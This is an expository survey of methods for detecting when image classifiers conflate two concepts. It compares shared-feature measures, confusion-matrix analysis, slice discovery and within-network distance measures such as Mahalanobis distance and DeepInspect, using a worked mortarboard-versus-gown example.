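# Detecting the concepts a classifier conflates from the features its classes share

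## What it means for a classifier to conflate two concepts

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories, or classes. It may sort photographs by the kind of animal they show, or emails into "spam" and "not spam". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the network's answers on example inputs match the answers that people gave. Because nobody writes the rules that the network follows, it can reach right answers by rules that nobody intended.

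A classifier conflates two concepts when it uses the same internal features to represent both, although people keep them apart. For instance, a photograph classifier may only weakly separate the mortarboard, the square cap that graduates wear, from the gown that usually goes with it. It can still label every test photograph correctly if none of them depends on the difference. Researchers have proposed several ways to find such cases in advance, most of which measure what two classes have in common. They compare one pair of classes at a time, and a classifier with 1,000 classes has 499,500 pairs (1,000 × 999 / 2).

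### From an input to a score

An image enters a network as a grid of numbers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called its activations. A feature is a unit in a layer, or a direction in the layer's activation space, that responds to some pattern in the input. The pattern may be a patch of yellow in an early layer and a wheel or a face in a late one.

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, treat a network as two parts, a "deep feature extractor" and a linear "decision layer". The extractor runs from the input up to the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. Its output is a list of numbers, z, with one entry for the strength of each feature. For the network that Wong and colleagues use on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the list has 2,048 entries. The decision layer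 then computes a score for each class c:

score(c) = w_c · z + b_c

w_c is a list of weights, one per feature, and the dot means "multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results". A positive weight makes the feature count as evidence for the class, a negative weight makes it count against, and a weight of zero leaves it out. The bias, b_c, raises or lowers the class's score by the same amount for every input. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

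Because the score is a sum, we can calculate how much each feature contributed to it. In an ordinary network, this calculation is exact only for the penultimate layer. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) designed networks in which it is also exact for earlier layers, so that every score is a sum of contributions from concepts. Classes share these concepts; for example, several classes use the same "wheel" concept.

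Developers usually split their labelled examples at random into a training set, used to adjust the network's weights, and a test set, held back to check the network on inputs it has not met. The random split makes the two sets alike, which limits what the test can establish. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the limit with a toy problem of telling stars from moons. The stars are always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons are smaller and always in the other two corners. A classifier could tell them apart by shape, number of white pixels or location. All three rules work on the training pictures and on any test pictures generated in the same way, so an experimenter cannot tell from the test score which rule the network has learned.

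### Confusion and conflation

A confusion is an observed error in which a classifier gives an input of one class the label of another. Researchers count these errors in a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted label. The cell where the row "mortarboard" meets the column "academic gown" holds the number of mortarboards that the classifier labeled as academic gowns.

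Conflation is a state inside the classifier that can exist before any error turns up. 37steps' *the recognition task*, an essay on pattern recognition, explains simply how it arises. People sort chairs, tables and bicycles consistently, so these classes are separable in the world. But reducing objects to features discards some of their differences, so different objects can end up with the same representation. In the notation above, two inputs with the same z get the same score for every class, and no choice of weights in the decision layer can separate them. In a milder case, z keeps the difference, but the decision layer gives the same features large weights for both classes.

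The phrase "concepts that people keep apart" excludes classes that experts cannot separate. The essay's exceptions are lung X-rays and microscope pictures of tissue, where an experienced pathologist may disagree with his own earlier verdict. A network that represents two such classes alike has not lost a distinction that anyone could have taught it.

Confusion alone is therefore weak evidence of conflation. *Identifying Confusion Trends in Concept-based XAI for Multi-Label Classification* (2026) uses "label confusion" for any difficulty in distinguishing classes with overlapping features or contexts that occur together, and suggests ambiguous data, wrong labels and "internal misinterpretation" as causes. Only the last is a problem in the network itself. If someone labels a photograph of a graduate in a cap and gown "mortarboard", a classifier that answers "academic gown" may have nothing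 wrong with it.

Class overlap means any measure of how much the features a classifier uses for two classes coincide. Much of the argument in this field is about whether such a measure supports a diagnosis of conflation.

### What decides between two classes

An account of one class at a time can leave the choice between two classes unexplained. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) has the example of the Alaskan malamute and the Siberian husky, two breeds whose separate explanations look almost the same, since each comes out as a picture of a more or less generic dog. To find out why a classifier prefers one class to another, subtract one score from the other. The difference is the margin between class a and class b:

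margin(a, b) = score(a) − score(b)

= (w_a · z + b_a) − (w_b · z + b_b)

= Σ_k (w_a,k − w_b,k) z_k + (b_a − b_b)

The sum runs over all features k, and b_a and b_b are the two biases. A positive margin means class a scores higher than class b. Each feature's contribution depends on the difference between its two weights, so a feature with a weight of 5 for both classes contributes (5 − 5) z_k, which is zero however strongly the feature responds. The decision between the classes therefore depends on the features they do not share or share unequally.

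Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, make the same subtraction for text classifiers, without the biases, and describe the result geometrically. Only the direction w_a − w_b in feature space affects the choice between the two classes. The part of z orthogonal to it contributes equally to both classes' scores, so removing it doesn't change which class scores higher. In a 2,048-dimensional space, 2,047 independent directions therefore have no effect on the choice between a given pair.

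Directions that cancel between two classes can still help the classifier separate both from other classes. A feature that responds to fur and pointed ears can raise the malamute and husky scores above those of every vehicle class without affecting which of the two scores higher. An investigator can use heavy sharing to tell which classes will compete for an input, but the winner depends on what remains after the shared directions cancel.

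Measuring overlap from the weights can be misleading. Adding 10 to every class's weight on a feature makes the classes appear to share that feature heavily, but it shifts all the scores for any given input by the same amount, so the margins and labels don't change.

### Caps, faces and gowns

A small classifier with made-up numbers, chosen to keep the sums easy, shows how these ideas relate. *Prototype Generation* (Tagade and Rumbelow, 2023) examined the same two classes in a real network. The example classifier has three features, each either present (1) or absent (0), and both biases are zero.

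| Feature | Weight for mortarboard | Weight for academic gown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Face | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Gown | 0 | 3 | −3 |

In a picture of a cap lying on a table, the cap adds 3 points to the score for mortarboard and 2 to the score for academic gown, so the label is right by only one point. If the picture instead shows the cap on someone's head and is cropped at the neck, mortarboard still scores 3, but academic gown scores 2 + 2 = 4. The classifier then labels the picture "academic gown" even though it contains no gown.

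The last column shows the same result, since the margin is cap − 2 × face − 3 × gown. If features can take values between 0 and 1, as they do in real networks, the margin for a fully visible cap with no gown becomes negative once the face feature rises above one half. A face in the background might therefore leave the label unchanged, while a portrait might reverse it.

Setting either the face weight or the cap weight for academic gown to zero is enough to prevent the error. The table gives the scores for the original classifier and both modified versions, with mortarboard first.

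| Picture | Right label | Original | No face weight | No shared cap weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap alone | Mortarboard | 3 to 2 | 3 to 2 | 3 to 0 |
| Gown alone | Academic gown | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| Gown and face | Academic gown | 0 to 5 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 5 |
| Cap and face | Mortarboard | 3 to 4 | 3 to 2 | 3 to 2 |

If the test set contains only pictures like those in the first three rows, all three classifiers label every picture correctly, so their confusion matrices are identical. More pictures of the same kind would not help tell them apart. This situation is called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) defines a training process as underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Those predictors may behave very differently in use.

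Testing may also fail to reveal the conflation if the pictures that would expose it are rare. If one mortarboard photograph in a hundred includes a face, a random test set with fifty mortarboard photographs will contain none with a face about 60 per cent of the time.

### Shortcuts and distribution shift

A network can treat a face as evidence for a gown because most photographs of gowns show somebody wearing one. The face is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. The standard illustration in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) is a classifier that has to separate landbirds from waterbirds and uses the background, land or water, rather than the bird. Some such correlations exist in the world, since waterbirds do spend more time on water. Others come from how people collected the data,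 as when a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the pictures of waterbirds.

Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task. If the aim were to label habitats, the background would be the right evidence and the bird would be the shortcut. In the invented example, the shared feature is the cap, which is legitimate evidence for "mortarboard" but a shortcut for "academic gown", because caps and gowns appear at the same ceremonies. A shared feature need not be a shortcut for either class. A wheel is part of both a bus and a lorry, so a classifier can correctly count it as evidence for both.

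A shortcut does little harm while the data stay the same. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) divides it into two main kinds. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right label for any given input does not. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of dogs and tested on drawings of dogs. In semantic shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes, for example when a classifier trained only on cats and dogs is given a fox. Tamang and colleagues attribute such changes to causes including biased selection of the training examples and environments that change after training.

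Covariate shift occurs when a classifier trained on shop photographs of mortarboards is used on photographs of people wearing them. The correct label is still "mortarboard", but the training set will contain few examples of a cap on a head. If 40 per cent of the mortarboards in deployment appear with a face and no gown, the original classifier will mislabel that 40 per cent, despite a perfect test score.

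### Where to look for conflation

An investigator who suspects conflation can start by counting which classes the classifier mistakes for which. A second method is to measure the distance between two classes inside the network, since classes with similar features should lie close together. A third is to list the features that two classes share and try to name them, which in the invented case would reveal the cap. The remaining methods use prototypes, a term with two meanings. A generated prototype is an input built by an optimisation procedure to score as highly as possible for one class; for "academic gown" it might well show a face. A part-prototype is a fragment of an example that a network stores and compares with new inputs to classify them, and two classes may use the same fragment.

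Researchers disagree about what such findings establish, including whether shared features amount to conflation at all. The three invented classifiers show why this is hard to settle. A common measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between two lists of weights, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine is about 0.49 for the original classifier. It rises to 0.55 without the face weight, although that version labels every picture in the table correctly, and falls to 0 without the shared cap weight.

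Another dispute is whether overlap reveals shortcuts. A list of shared features would include the cap but omit the face, which has weight for only one of the two classes and determines the classifier's choice between them. The last dispute is whether overlap predicts real errors when the data change. That depends partly on how often caps and faces appear together in the new photographs, which can't be determined from the weights.

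## The case for reading conflation from the errors themselves

A classifier's errors on new photographs, unlike its weights, reflect how often caps and faces appear together in those photographs. If the classifier calls one mortarboard in five an academic gown, the developer knows how often it mixes up the two classes without examining its features. This is the main argument for starting from behaviour. People use a classifier for its labels, so shared features do no harm if the classifier never mixes up the two classes in use.

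*Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of classes that share features but are rarely confused. In GoogLeNet, an image network from 2014, some units respond strongly to both wheeled vehicles and mammals because they detect a pose that the two have in common. Yet the networks in the study rarely mistook a natural object for an artifact. An investigator who looked only for shared features might suspect a conflation that the errors do not support.

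Behaviour is also easy to observe, since this requires only labelled inputs and the classifier's predictions. The same method therefore works on a neural network, a decision tree or a commercial service whose weights are secret. An investigator can even compare two classifiers whose internal features have nothing in common, as long as both use the same labels.

### From counts to a measure of similarity

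The raw counts in a confusion matrix depend on how many examples of each class the test set contains. Suppose it has 200 malamutes and 20 huskies, and the classifier calls 20 of the malamutes huskies and 4 of the huskies malamutes. The counts make the malamutes look like the bigger problem, but the error rates are 10 per cent for malamutes and 20 per cent for huskies. The usual correction, which *Fusion for Evaluation of Image Classification in Uncertain Environments* (2008) sets out, is to divide each row by the size of its class:

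p(j | i) = n_ij / N_i

Here n_ij is the number of examples of class i that the classifier labelled j, and N_i is the number of examples of class i.

Each class pair still has two rates, while a measure of how alike two classes are should have one value. The simplest solution is to average the rates, which gives 15 per cent for the two dogs. Averaging discards the direction of the confusion, which some practitioners want to know. In the survey behind *Neo* (2021), a tool for displaying confusion matrices, one respondent who works on language looked specifically for which of two classes the model mistakes for the other. But a large difference between the two rates may only mean that the classifier favours one of the labels.

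Psychologists had met the same problem when they studied how people mix up sounds and shapes. In 1957 Shepard, in *Stimulus and response generalization*, assumed that the probability of confusing two stimuli decays exponentially with the psychological distance between them, so that error rates could serve to measure the distance. A choice rule associated with another psychologist, R. Duncan Luce, separates likeness from a preference for one answer:

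p(j | i) = b_j η_ij / Σ_k b_k η_ik

The similarity η_ij is the same in both directions and equals 1 for a class compared with itself. The bias b_j measures how readily the person, or the classifier, gives the answer j. Multiplying the two error rates and dividing by the two rates of correct answers makes the biases cancel:

η_ij = √[ p(j | i) p(i | j) / ( p(i | i) p(j | j) ) ]

For the dogs, the similarity is √[(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.8)], or one sixth. On Shepard's assumption, the distance is −ln(1/6), about 1.8. A practical weakness of the formula is that the similarity is zero if one of the two errors happens not to occur in the test set, however common the other is.

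A softer version of the matrix also uses the images that the classifier got right. Most classifiers can turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The soft confusion of class i with class j is the average probability that the classifier gives to j over all the examples of i:

s(j | i) = (1/N_i) Σ P(j | x), summed over the examples x of class i

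The soft matrix includes near misses. The invented classifier labels a cap on a table correctly, by 3 points to 2, but the softmax probability of "academic gown" is e² / (e³ + e²), or 0.27. Removing the weight that links the cap to academic gown lowers this to 0.05. The soft matrix can therefore differ between two classifiers whose ordinary confusion matrices are identical. But it does not show the other repair, removing the face weight, because the probability of "academic gown" for an image of the cap alone stays at 0.27.

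### Groups of confused classes

Once every pair of classes has a similarity, a standard clustering procedure can sort the classes into groups. It starts with each class on its own and merges the two most similar ones. It then averages the merged classes' similarities to every other class and merges the most similar pair again, repeating until one group remains. If malamutes and huskies have an average confusion rate of 15 per cent, buses and lorries 8 per cent, and every dog–vehicle pair 0.1 per cent, the procedure joins the dogs, then the vehicles, and finally the two groups. The sequence of merges forms a tree, which the investigator can cut at any level.

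Interest in such trees grew with the number of classes. In *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?*, Deng, Berg and colleagues (2010) ran experiments on categories from ImageNet, which takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific. In slides summarizing the lessons, the ImageNet team (2010) said that computation, size, density and hierarchy all matter. According to Alsallakh and colleagues, Deng's team concluded from the experiments that visual categories are naturally hierarchical.

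Alsallakh and colleagues then looked for the hierarchy in the errors. They ran publicly available networks on ImageNet's validation images and reordered the rows and columns of each confusion matrix so that similar classes were side by side. Two blocks along the diagonal, one of natural objects and one of artifacts, contained more than 98 per cent of the errors, and each contained smaller blocks. Nobody had given the networks the hierarchy. When the team trained AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, the main blocks appeared after a single pass through the training data.

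They also tested whether the groups were useful by adding branches to AlexNet, trained to predict each image's group, and removing them after training. The share of images whose correct label was not among the network's top five predictions fell from 19.6 to 13.0 per cent. The gain may not come entirely from the hierarchy, because the branches also gave the early layers a more direct training signal, and the comparison with standard AlexNet does not separate the two effects.

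Errors outside the blocks may be more useful for finding conflation than those inside. Labelling a malamute as a husky is an expected error, but repeated confusion between distant classes needs an explanation. Testing the network's behaviour can sometimes provide one. When Alsallakh and colleagues converted the validation images to grey, GoogLeNet's precision fell by 60 percentage points for fruit and 67 for prepared dishes, but barely changed for wheeled vehicles. The network also began to mistake food for cookware, fungi and fish. The test showed that the network relied on colour to recognise food, and it didn't require access to the network's features.

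### Confusion in image-text models

Recent work has applied the same idea to models such as CLIP, which represents pictures and captions in a common space and chooses the class whose caption lies closest to the picture. *CAPT* (Shao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that the errors of such models are concentrated in particular pairs of classes. On a set of pet photographs, a model mislabelled terriers as bulldogs 30 times and rarely as anything else. On satellite images, a model mislabelled permanent crop land as pasture 230 times, while most of its other confusions occurred fewer than ten times each.

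CAPT, short for confusion-aware prompt tuning, uses these errors to train the model further. It first stores the images that an existing model got wrong, filed by class pair. For each new image it takes the model's favourite class and scores every rival class i:

S_i = (1 + n_i / Σ n) C_i

C_i is the model's probability for class i, and n_i is the number of stored errors that link the favourite to class i. A rival with a probability of 0.20 that accounts for 30 of 40 stored errors scores 1.75 × 0.20 = 0.35, which ranks it above a rival with a probability of 0.30 and no stored errors. A language model then describes how the favourite and its rivals are alike and how they differ. For each rival, CAPT also retrieves the stored error most similar to the new image. It then trains small added modules on all this information while keeping the original network fixed.

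Averaged over 11 datasets, CAPT corrected 50.72 per cent of the stored errors, but overall accuracy improved only slightly. On the classes used in training, CAPT averaged 87.41 per cent, compared with 86.96 for PromptKD, the model that supplied the stored errors. Correcting half of PromptKD's errors on these classes would have added about 6.5 points. Either the stored errors were easier to correct than those on the test images, or new errors replaced most of the old ones.

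Shao and colleagues corrected 64 per cent of the errors when they built the store from plain CLIP, and 39 per cent when they built it from another tuned model, MaPLe. They report that different models share many stable confusions but that the stored examples differ considerably between models, so a list of confused pairs depends on the model as well as the classes.

### Grouping errors by what the pictures show

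A cell of the confusion matrix can show that some mortarboards were classified as academic gowns, but not that those were the mortarboards people were wearing. Slice discovery supplies this detail by looking for slices, which are groups of inputs that share some content and on which the classifier does badly. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes classifiers trained to find collapsed lungs in X-rays. They learned to rely on the chest drains that doctors use to treat the condition, so they often missed collapsed lungs in patients without a drain.

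Their program, Domino, works in three steps. A separate model such as CLIP turns each input into a list of numbers, z, that reflects its content. Domino then fits a set of overlapping clusters to the data. Each cluster has its own region of content, its own mix of true labels y and its own mix of predicted labels ŷ, and the fit favours clusters that make the following product large:

P(cluster) × P(z | cluster) × P(y | cluster)^γ × P(ŷ | cluster)^γ

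The larger γ is, the more Domino favours clusters with a single kind of error over clusters with similar content. Finally, it picks the phrase whose representation best matches what sets the cluster apart from its most common class.

To test Domino, the team built 1,235 cases with a known weak slice, using photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. It found the slice in 36 per cent of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It needs nothing from the classifier except its outputs. On photographs, replacing CLIP's representation with the trained classifier's own last-layer activations lowered precision by nearly 15 points. This supports looking for weak slices without using the classifier's internal activations, although the gap was much smaller when the classifier had learned to rely on something correlated with the label.

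In those correlation cases, using the cells of the confusion matrix as slices beat Domino's clustering on photographs, probably because such errors already fall into the right cells. If a classifier mistakes a drain for a collapsed lung, its false alarms are mostly healthy lungs with drains and its misses are mostly collapsed lungs without them.

A slice helps a developer only if someone can say correctly what is wrong with it. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 computer science students. Each student saw 12 groups of photographs and described the kind of picture on which an object detector failed, such as broccoli on a pizza. The groups came from Domino, from a similar program called PlaneSpot, or from a random draw of the detector's errors. The researchers then gathered a sample of pictures that fitted each description, and counted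 the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general.

By this standard, 73 per cent of the descriptions based on Domino's groups were correct, against 49 per cent for PlaneSpot and 35 per cent for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The errors were objects that the detector missed, not confusions between two classes, so the result is only indirect evidence about conflation.

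How well a description fitted its group was a poor guide to whether it was correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures shown were correct 60 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all descriptions based on the two programs. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the programs, which search for errors, may collect the few failures from a kind of picture that the detector usually handles well. The students also disagreed about what they saw, and all three who looked at the same group gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups.

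Later methods add a check. *GH-ESD* (2025), from researchers at Apple, uses a language model to propose causes of failure, finds the examples that fit each cause, and tests statistically whether errors rise with it. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), which studies models that detect toxic text, a person confirms whether selected examples belong to a suspected group, and the program uses the answers to refine the group.

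### What fifty images can miss

All these methods need errors to analyse, and a test set may contain very few for any one pair of classes. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so an error that affects 1 per cent of mortarboards has a probability of 0.99^50, or about 0.61, of not appearing at all. The probability of seeing it at least twice, which would give some reason to think it isn't a fluke, is only 0.09. A tester needs 299 mortarboards for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error even once. Finding no such errors in 50 images rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only error rates above about 6 per cent.

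A classifier with 1,000 classes has 999,000 possible confusions, counting each direction separately. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, it makes 5,000 errors on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, so at least 994,000 of the off-diagonal cells in its confusion matrix are empty. Errors can also be sparse in smaller problems. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) recommends using common misclassifications to learn about the limits of a classifier's features, but in its own example, the main confusion for one of the three worst-classified classes is based on three objects.

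In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed every mistake that a strong classifier with three billion parameters made on 20,000 ImageNet images. The 378 images it really got wrong produced 481 confusions, because an image can have several right labels. Most of the confused pairs occurred only once or twice, and the two most frequent, one of lizards and one of lemurs, occurred five times each. The researchers found no consistent pattern in which classes the classifier confused.

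The number of classes probably explains much of the apparent contradiction between this and the stable pairs that Shao and colleagues found. Their satellite dataset has 10 classes, so its errors can fall among only 45 pairs, while ImageNet has 499,500 pairs.

Users of the matrix can get more out of a small test set by pooling classes or classifiers. Ten dog breeds with 50 images each give 500 images to test whether a classifier mistakes dogs for wolves. Patterns at this level were still visible even in the data of Vasudevan and colleagues, who judged 78 per cent of the mistakes to be between similar kinds of thing. But pooling classes cannot show which two breeds the classifier conflates. Pooling several classifiers keeps the individual pairs, but earlier research cited by Vasudevan's team found that independently trained networks tend to fail on the same images, so testing ten networks on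 the same 50 images gives far less information than testing one network on 500. The soft matrix uses every image, but it too will miss an error that depends on a face if no test image includes one.

### When the label is at fault

Some apparent confusions are correct answers. Vasudevan's panel of five reviewers examined 676 apparent mistakes and found that in 298 of them (44 per cent), the network's answer was right or debatable, or the official label was faulty. The paper takes its title from a picture of an unbaked bagel that was labelled "dough" and that the network called "bagel". The team also found 797 validation images with exact copies in the training set, and every copy had a different label, so a network that learned the training labels perfectly would be marked wrong on those images.

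*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) automated this kind of review and applied it to 962 models. The program first removes from the error count any answers that are right because class definitions overlap. ImageNet has the class "tusker", for any animal with tusks, alongside "African elephant", so calling an African elephant a tusker is not a mistake. The program then removes answers that correctly name something else in the picture, such as the barn behind an ox. These missing labels explained up to 60 per cent of a model's errors. They are a particular problem when looking for conflation, because they inflate the confusion counts of classes that often appear in the same photograph, like mortarboards and gowns.

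People who rely on the matrix can reply that it is a good tool for finding such faults. Alsallakh and colleagues filtered for frequent confusions and found duplicate classes ("sunglass" and "sunglasses"), classes that were parts of others ("wing" and "airplane") and other defects. Together these affected about 5 per cent of ImageNet's classes. Respondents in *Neo* used confusion matrices to compare different teams' labels for the same data. *Page image classification for content-specific data processing* (2025), which sorts scanned pages with CLIP and several image-only networks, recommends checking the labels whenever the same confusion recurs across models. Looking inside the network does not avoid the problem either, because the network learned its features from the same labels.

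Real errors also remain after the labels are corrected. Of the 378 mistakes that survived the review by Vasudevan's panel, 41 per cent would be obviously wrong to a person who understood the classes, such as taking pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle. Across the models that Peychev and colleagues studied, the share of errors with no milder explanation fell as accuracy rose. An investigator therefore has fewer serious errors to learn from in a more accurate model.

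Sorting errors by cause is harder than counting them. The automated review assigns each error to the mildest category that fits, so it labels a confusion between two similar classes "fine-grained" even when a shortcut caused it. Vasudevan's panel reviewed one network's errors by hand and attributed 52 of them to spurious correlations. The automated review put 7 of those 52 in the same category.

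## The case for measuring the distance between classes inside the network

A test set with fifty images per class will probably miss an error that affects one image in a hundred. The network's activations provide more evidence, because every image produces them, whether or not the network labels it correctly. If two classes produce nearly the same activations, the decision layer has little to separate them by, and a small change in an image may move it from one class to the other. Researchers who measure distances between classes therefore expect the network to confuse the closest pairs. They can measure these distances from images without observing any errors, and some methods don't need labels either.

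### How separation determines the error

The simplest model assumes that each class's activations follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and that both classes have the same spread. Take a single feature that averages 0 for malamutes and Δ for huskies, with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes. If the two breeds are equally common, the best boundary lies halfway between the averages, so a malamute gets the wrong label when its value exceeds Δ/2. The error rate is the same for both breeds:

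error = Φ(−Δ/2)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The error is 15.9 per cent at Δ = 2 and 2.3 per cent at Δ = 4, so this doubling of the distance divides the error by about seven.

With many features, as Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, explain, the same formula holds if Δ is the distance between the class means after correcting for spread. This is the Mahalanobis distance:

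Δ² = (μ_a − μ_b)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ_a − μ_b)

Here μ_a and μ_b are the lists of average activations for the two classes. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together.

The result is the lowest error that any classifier could achieve with those features. A trained network may do worse. But in a simple case reported in *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (2026), a network trained to separate two normal distributions whose means were one standard deviation apart nearly reached the lowest possible error of 30.9 per cent.

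The idea of predicting confusions this way is older than deep learning. Hjort (1986), in *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition*, worked on software that read symbols on maps. For any new set of features, he wanted to answer questions such as "Between which pairs of classes can confusion be expected?" He called such questions "admittedly ambitious" and proposed a generalised Mahalanobis distance to help answer them.

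### Why raw distance misleads

Suppose two classes have means 4 units apart. If the standard deviation is 1, then Δ = 4 and the error is 2.3 per cent. With the same means and a standard deviation of 2, Δ = 2 and the error is 15.9 per cent. Theisen's team used this effect to make artificial versions of standard image datasets harder to classify. They kept the class means fixed, widened the spread, and proved that the lowest possible error never falls as the spread grows.

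The direction of the spread matters as well. Suppose that within every class, two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Malamutes average 1 higher than huskies on both features, while buses average 1 higher than lorries on one feature and 1 lower on the other. The raw distance is 1.41 for both pairs. But individual dogs vary mostly along the same line that separates the breeds, so their Mahalanobis distance is only 1.05 and the error is 30 per cent. For the vehicles, the distance is 3.16 and the error is 6 per cent.

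Raw distance also depends on the arbitrary scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation by ten makes all the raw distances ten times larger but doesn't change the Mahalanobis distance. It doesn't change the lowest possible error either, since Theisen and colleagues proved that this error stays the same under any reversible transformation of the features.

The correction needs a lot of data. A network with 2,048 penultimate features has a covariance matrix with about two million distinct entries, and a matrix estimated from 100 images has no inverse. Many researchers therefore ignore the correlations between features, or use raw distance and assume that the spreads are similar. *A Structured Approach to the Analysis of Remote Sensing Images* (2019) recommends using a separation estimated from data as a qualitative guide, not to calculate the error.

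Even an exact distance does not determine which class will have the higher error rate. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026) extends the formula to classes of unequal frequency. If malamutes are ten times as common as huskies and Δ = 2, the boundary that minimises total errors lies well to the husky side and mislabels 56 per cent of huskies but only 1.6 per cent of malamutes.

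### Bounds that do not need a bell curve

Real activations rarely follow a normal distribution, so theorists have looked for bounds on the error that hold more generally, but these tend to be loose. *Empirically Estimable Classification Bounds Based on a New Divergence Measure* (2014) compares several on two normal classes whose means are 2.56 standard deviations apart, where the lowest possible error is 10 per cent. A bound based on the Mahalanobis distance gives an upper limit of 18.95 per cent, and the Bhattacharyya bound gives 22.04 per cent.

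Dean and Sarkar (2024), in *Minimizing Chebyshev Prototype Risk Magically Mitigates the Perils of Overfitting*, derive a bound for the penultimate layer of a network without assuming any particular distribution. They describe each class by its mean activations and measure how similar an image is to its own class mean by the cosine of the angle between them. Chebyshev's inequality, a standard result about random quantities, then gives:

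P(similarity differs from its average by D or more) ≤ V / D²

V is the variance of the similarity within the class, and D is one minus the average cosine between this class's mean and those of the other classes. If V is 0.01 and D is 0.5, at most 4 per cent of images can stray that far. If D is 0.2, the limit rises to 25 per cent. Like the normal model, the bound depends mainly on the distance between classes relative to the spread within them. However, it limits how many images stray from their class mean, and not all of those will get the wrong label.

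Dean and Sarkar use the bound to train networks, by rewarding a small V and a large D, and report less overfitting in many of their tests. The bound is less suitable for finding conflated pairs, because D averages over all the other classes. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, a class could have a cosine of 0.95 with one neighbour and zero with the other 998, and D would still be 0.999. The Fisher ratio, which *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-III* (2026) applies to a more recent type of network, has the same drawback. It divides the variation between class means by the variation within classes, to give a single number for all the classes.

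### DeepInspect

In *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors*, Tian, Zhong and colleagues (2019) turned the idea into a testing tool called DeepInspect, which compares every pair of classes. They designed it for a customer who has received a trained classifier and can look inside it, but has no labels for the images it will classify.

DeepInspect runs the images through the network and sorts them by predicted label. It counts a neuron as active for an image if the neuron's output exceeds 0.5, and works out how often each neuron is active for each class:

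P(i | a) = (images labelled a that activate neuron i) / (all images labelled a)

If one picture of a cow activates neurons 1, 2 and 3 and another activates neurons 3, 4 and 5, the list for "cow" is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5). For ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the list has 26,560 entries. The distance between two classes is the ordinary Euclidean distance between their lists:

d(a, b) = √ Σ_i [P(i | a) − P(i | b)]²

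A class with the list (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0) would lie 0.5 from "cow", and one with the list (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) would lie 1.41 away. DeepInspect calculates the distance between every pair of classes and flags the pairs whose distance is more than one standard deviation below the average.

This is a raw distance, so it does not correct for neurons that vary together. If a hundred neurons all respond to snow, DeepInspect counts the snow a hundred times. The threshold of 0.5 is also arbitrary, although in tests on two datasets the results changed little for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.75.

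The team used labelled test images to check whether the flagged pairs were the right ones. For images with one label, they averaged the two error rates for each pair. Photographs in COCO, another standard dataset, each show several objects, so for these they measured how often the network reported both classes when only one was present, such as reporting a mouse and a keyboard when the image had a keyboard but no mouse. They counted a pair as truly confused if its rate was more than one standard deviation above the average.

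Closer pairs had higher confusion rates. The rank correlation between distance and confusion was −0.55 on COCO and −0.86 for a small network trained on CIFAR-10 to withstand deliberate tampering with its inputs. CIFAR-10 has only 10 classes, so the stronger correlation comes from 45 pairs, five of which were truly confused.

The next table gives results for three larger sets of classes. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that were truly confused, and recall is the share of truly confused pairs that DeepInspect flagged. The last two columns give precision for the closest 1 per cent of pairs, as measured by DeepInspect and by a simpler method that compares the classes' weights in the final layer.

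| Dataset | Class pairs | Precision | Recall | Precision of random choice | DeepInspect, closest 1% | Final-layer weights, closest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 3,160 | 0.350 | 0.775 | 0.056 | 1.000 | 0.839 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4,950 | 0.261 | 0.718 | 0.057 | 0.796 | 0.449 |
| ImageNet | 499,500 | 0.054 | 0.617 | 0.013 | 0.215 | 0.319 |

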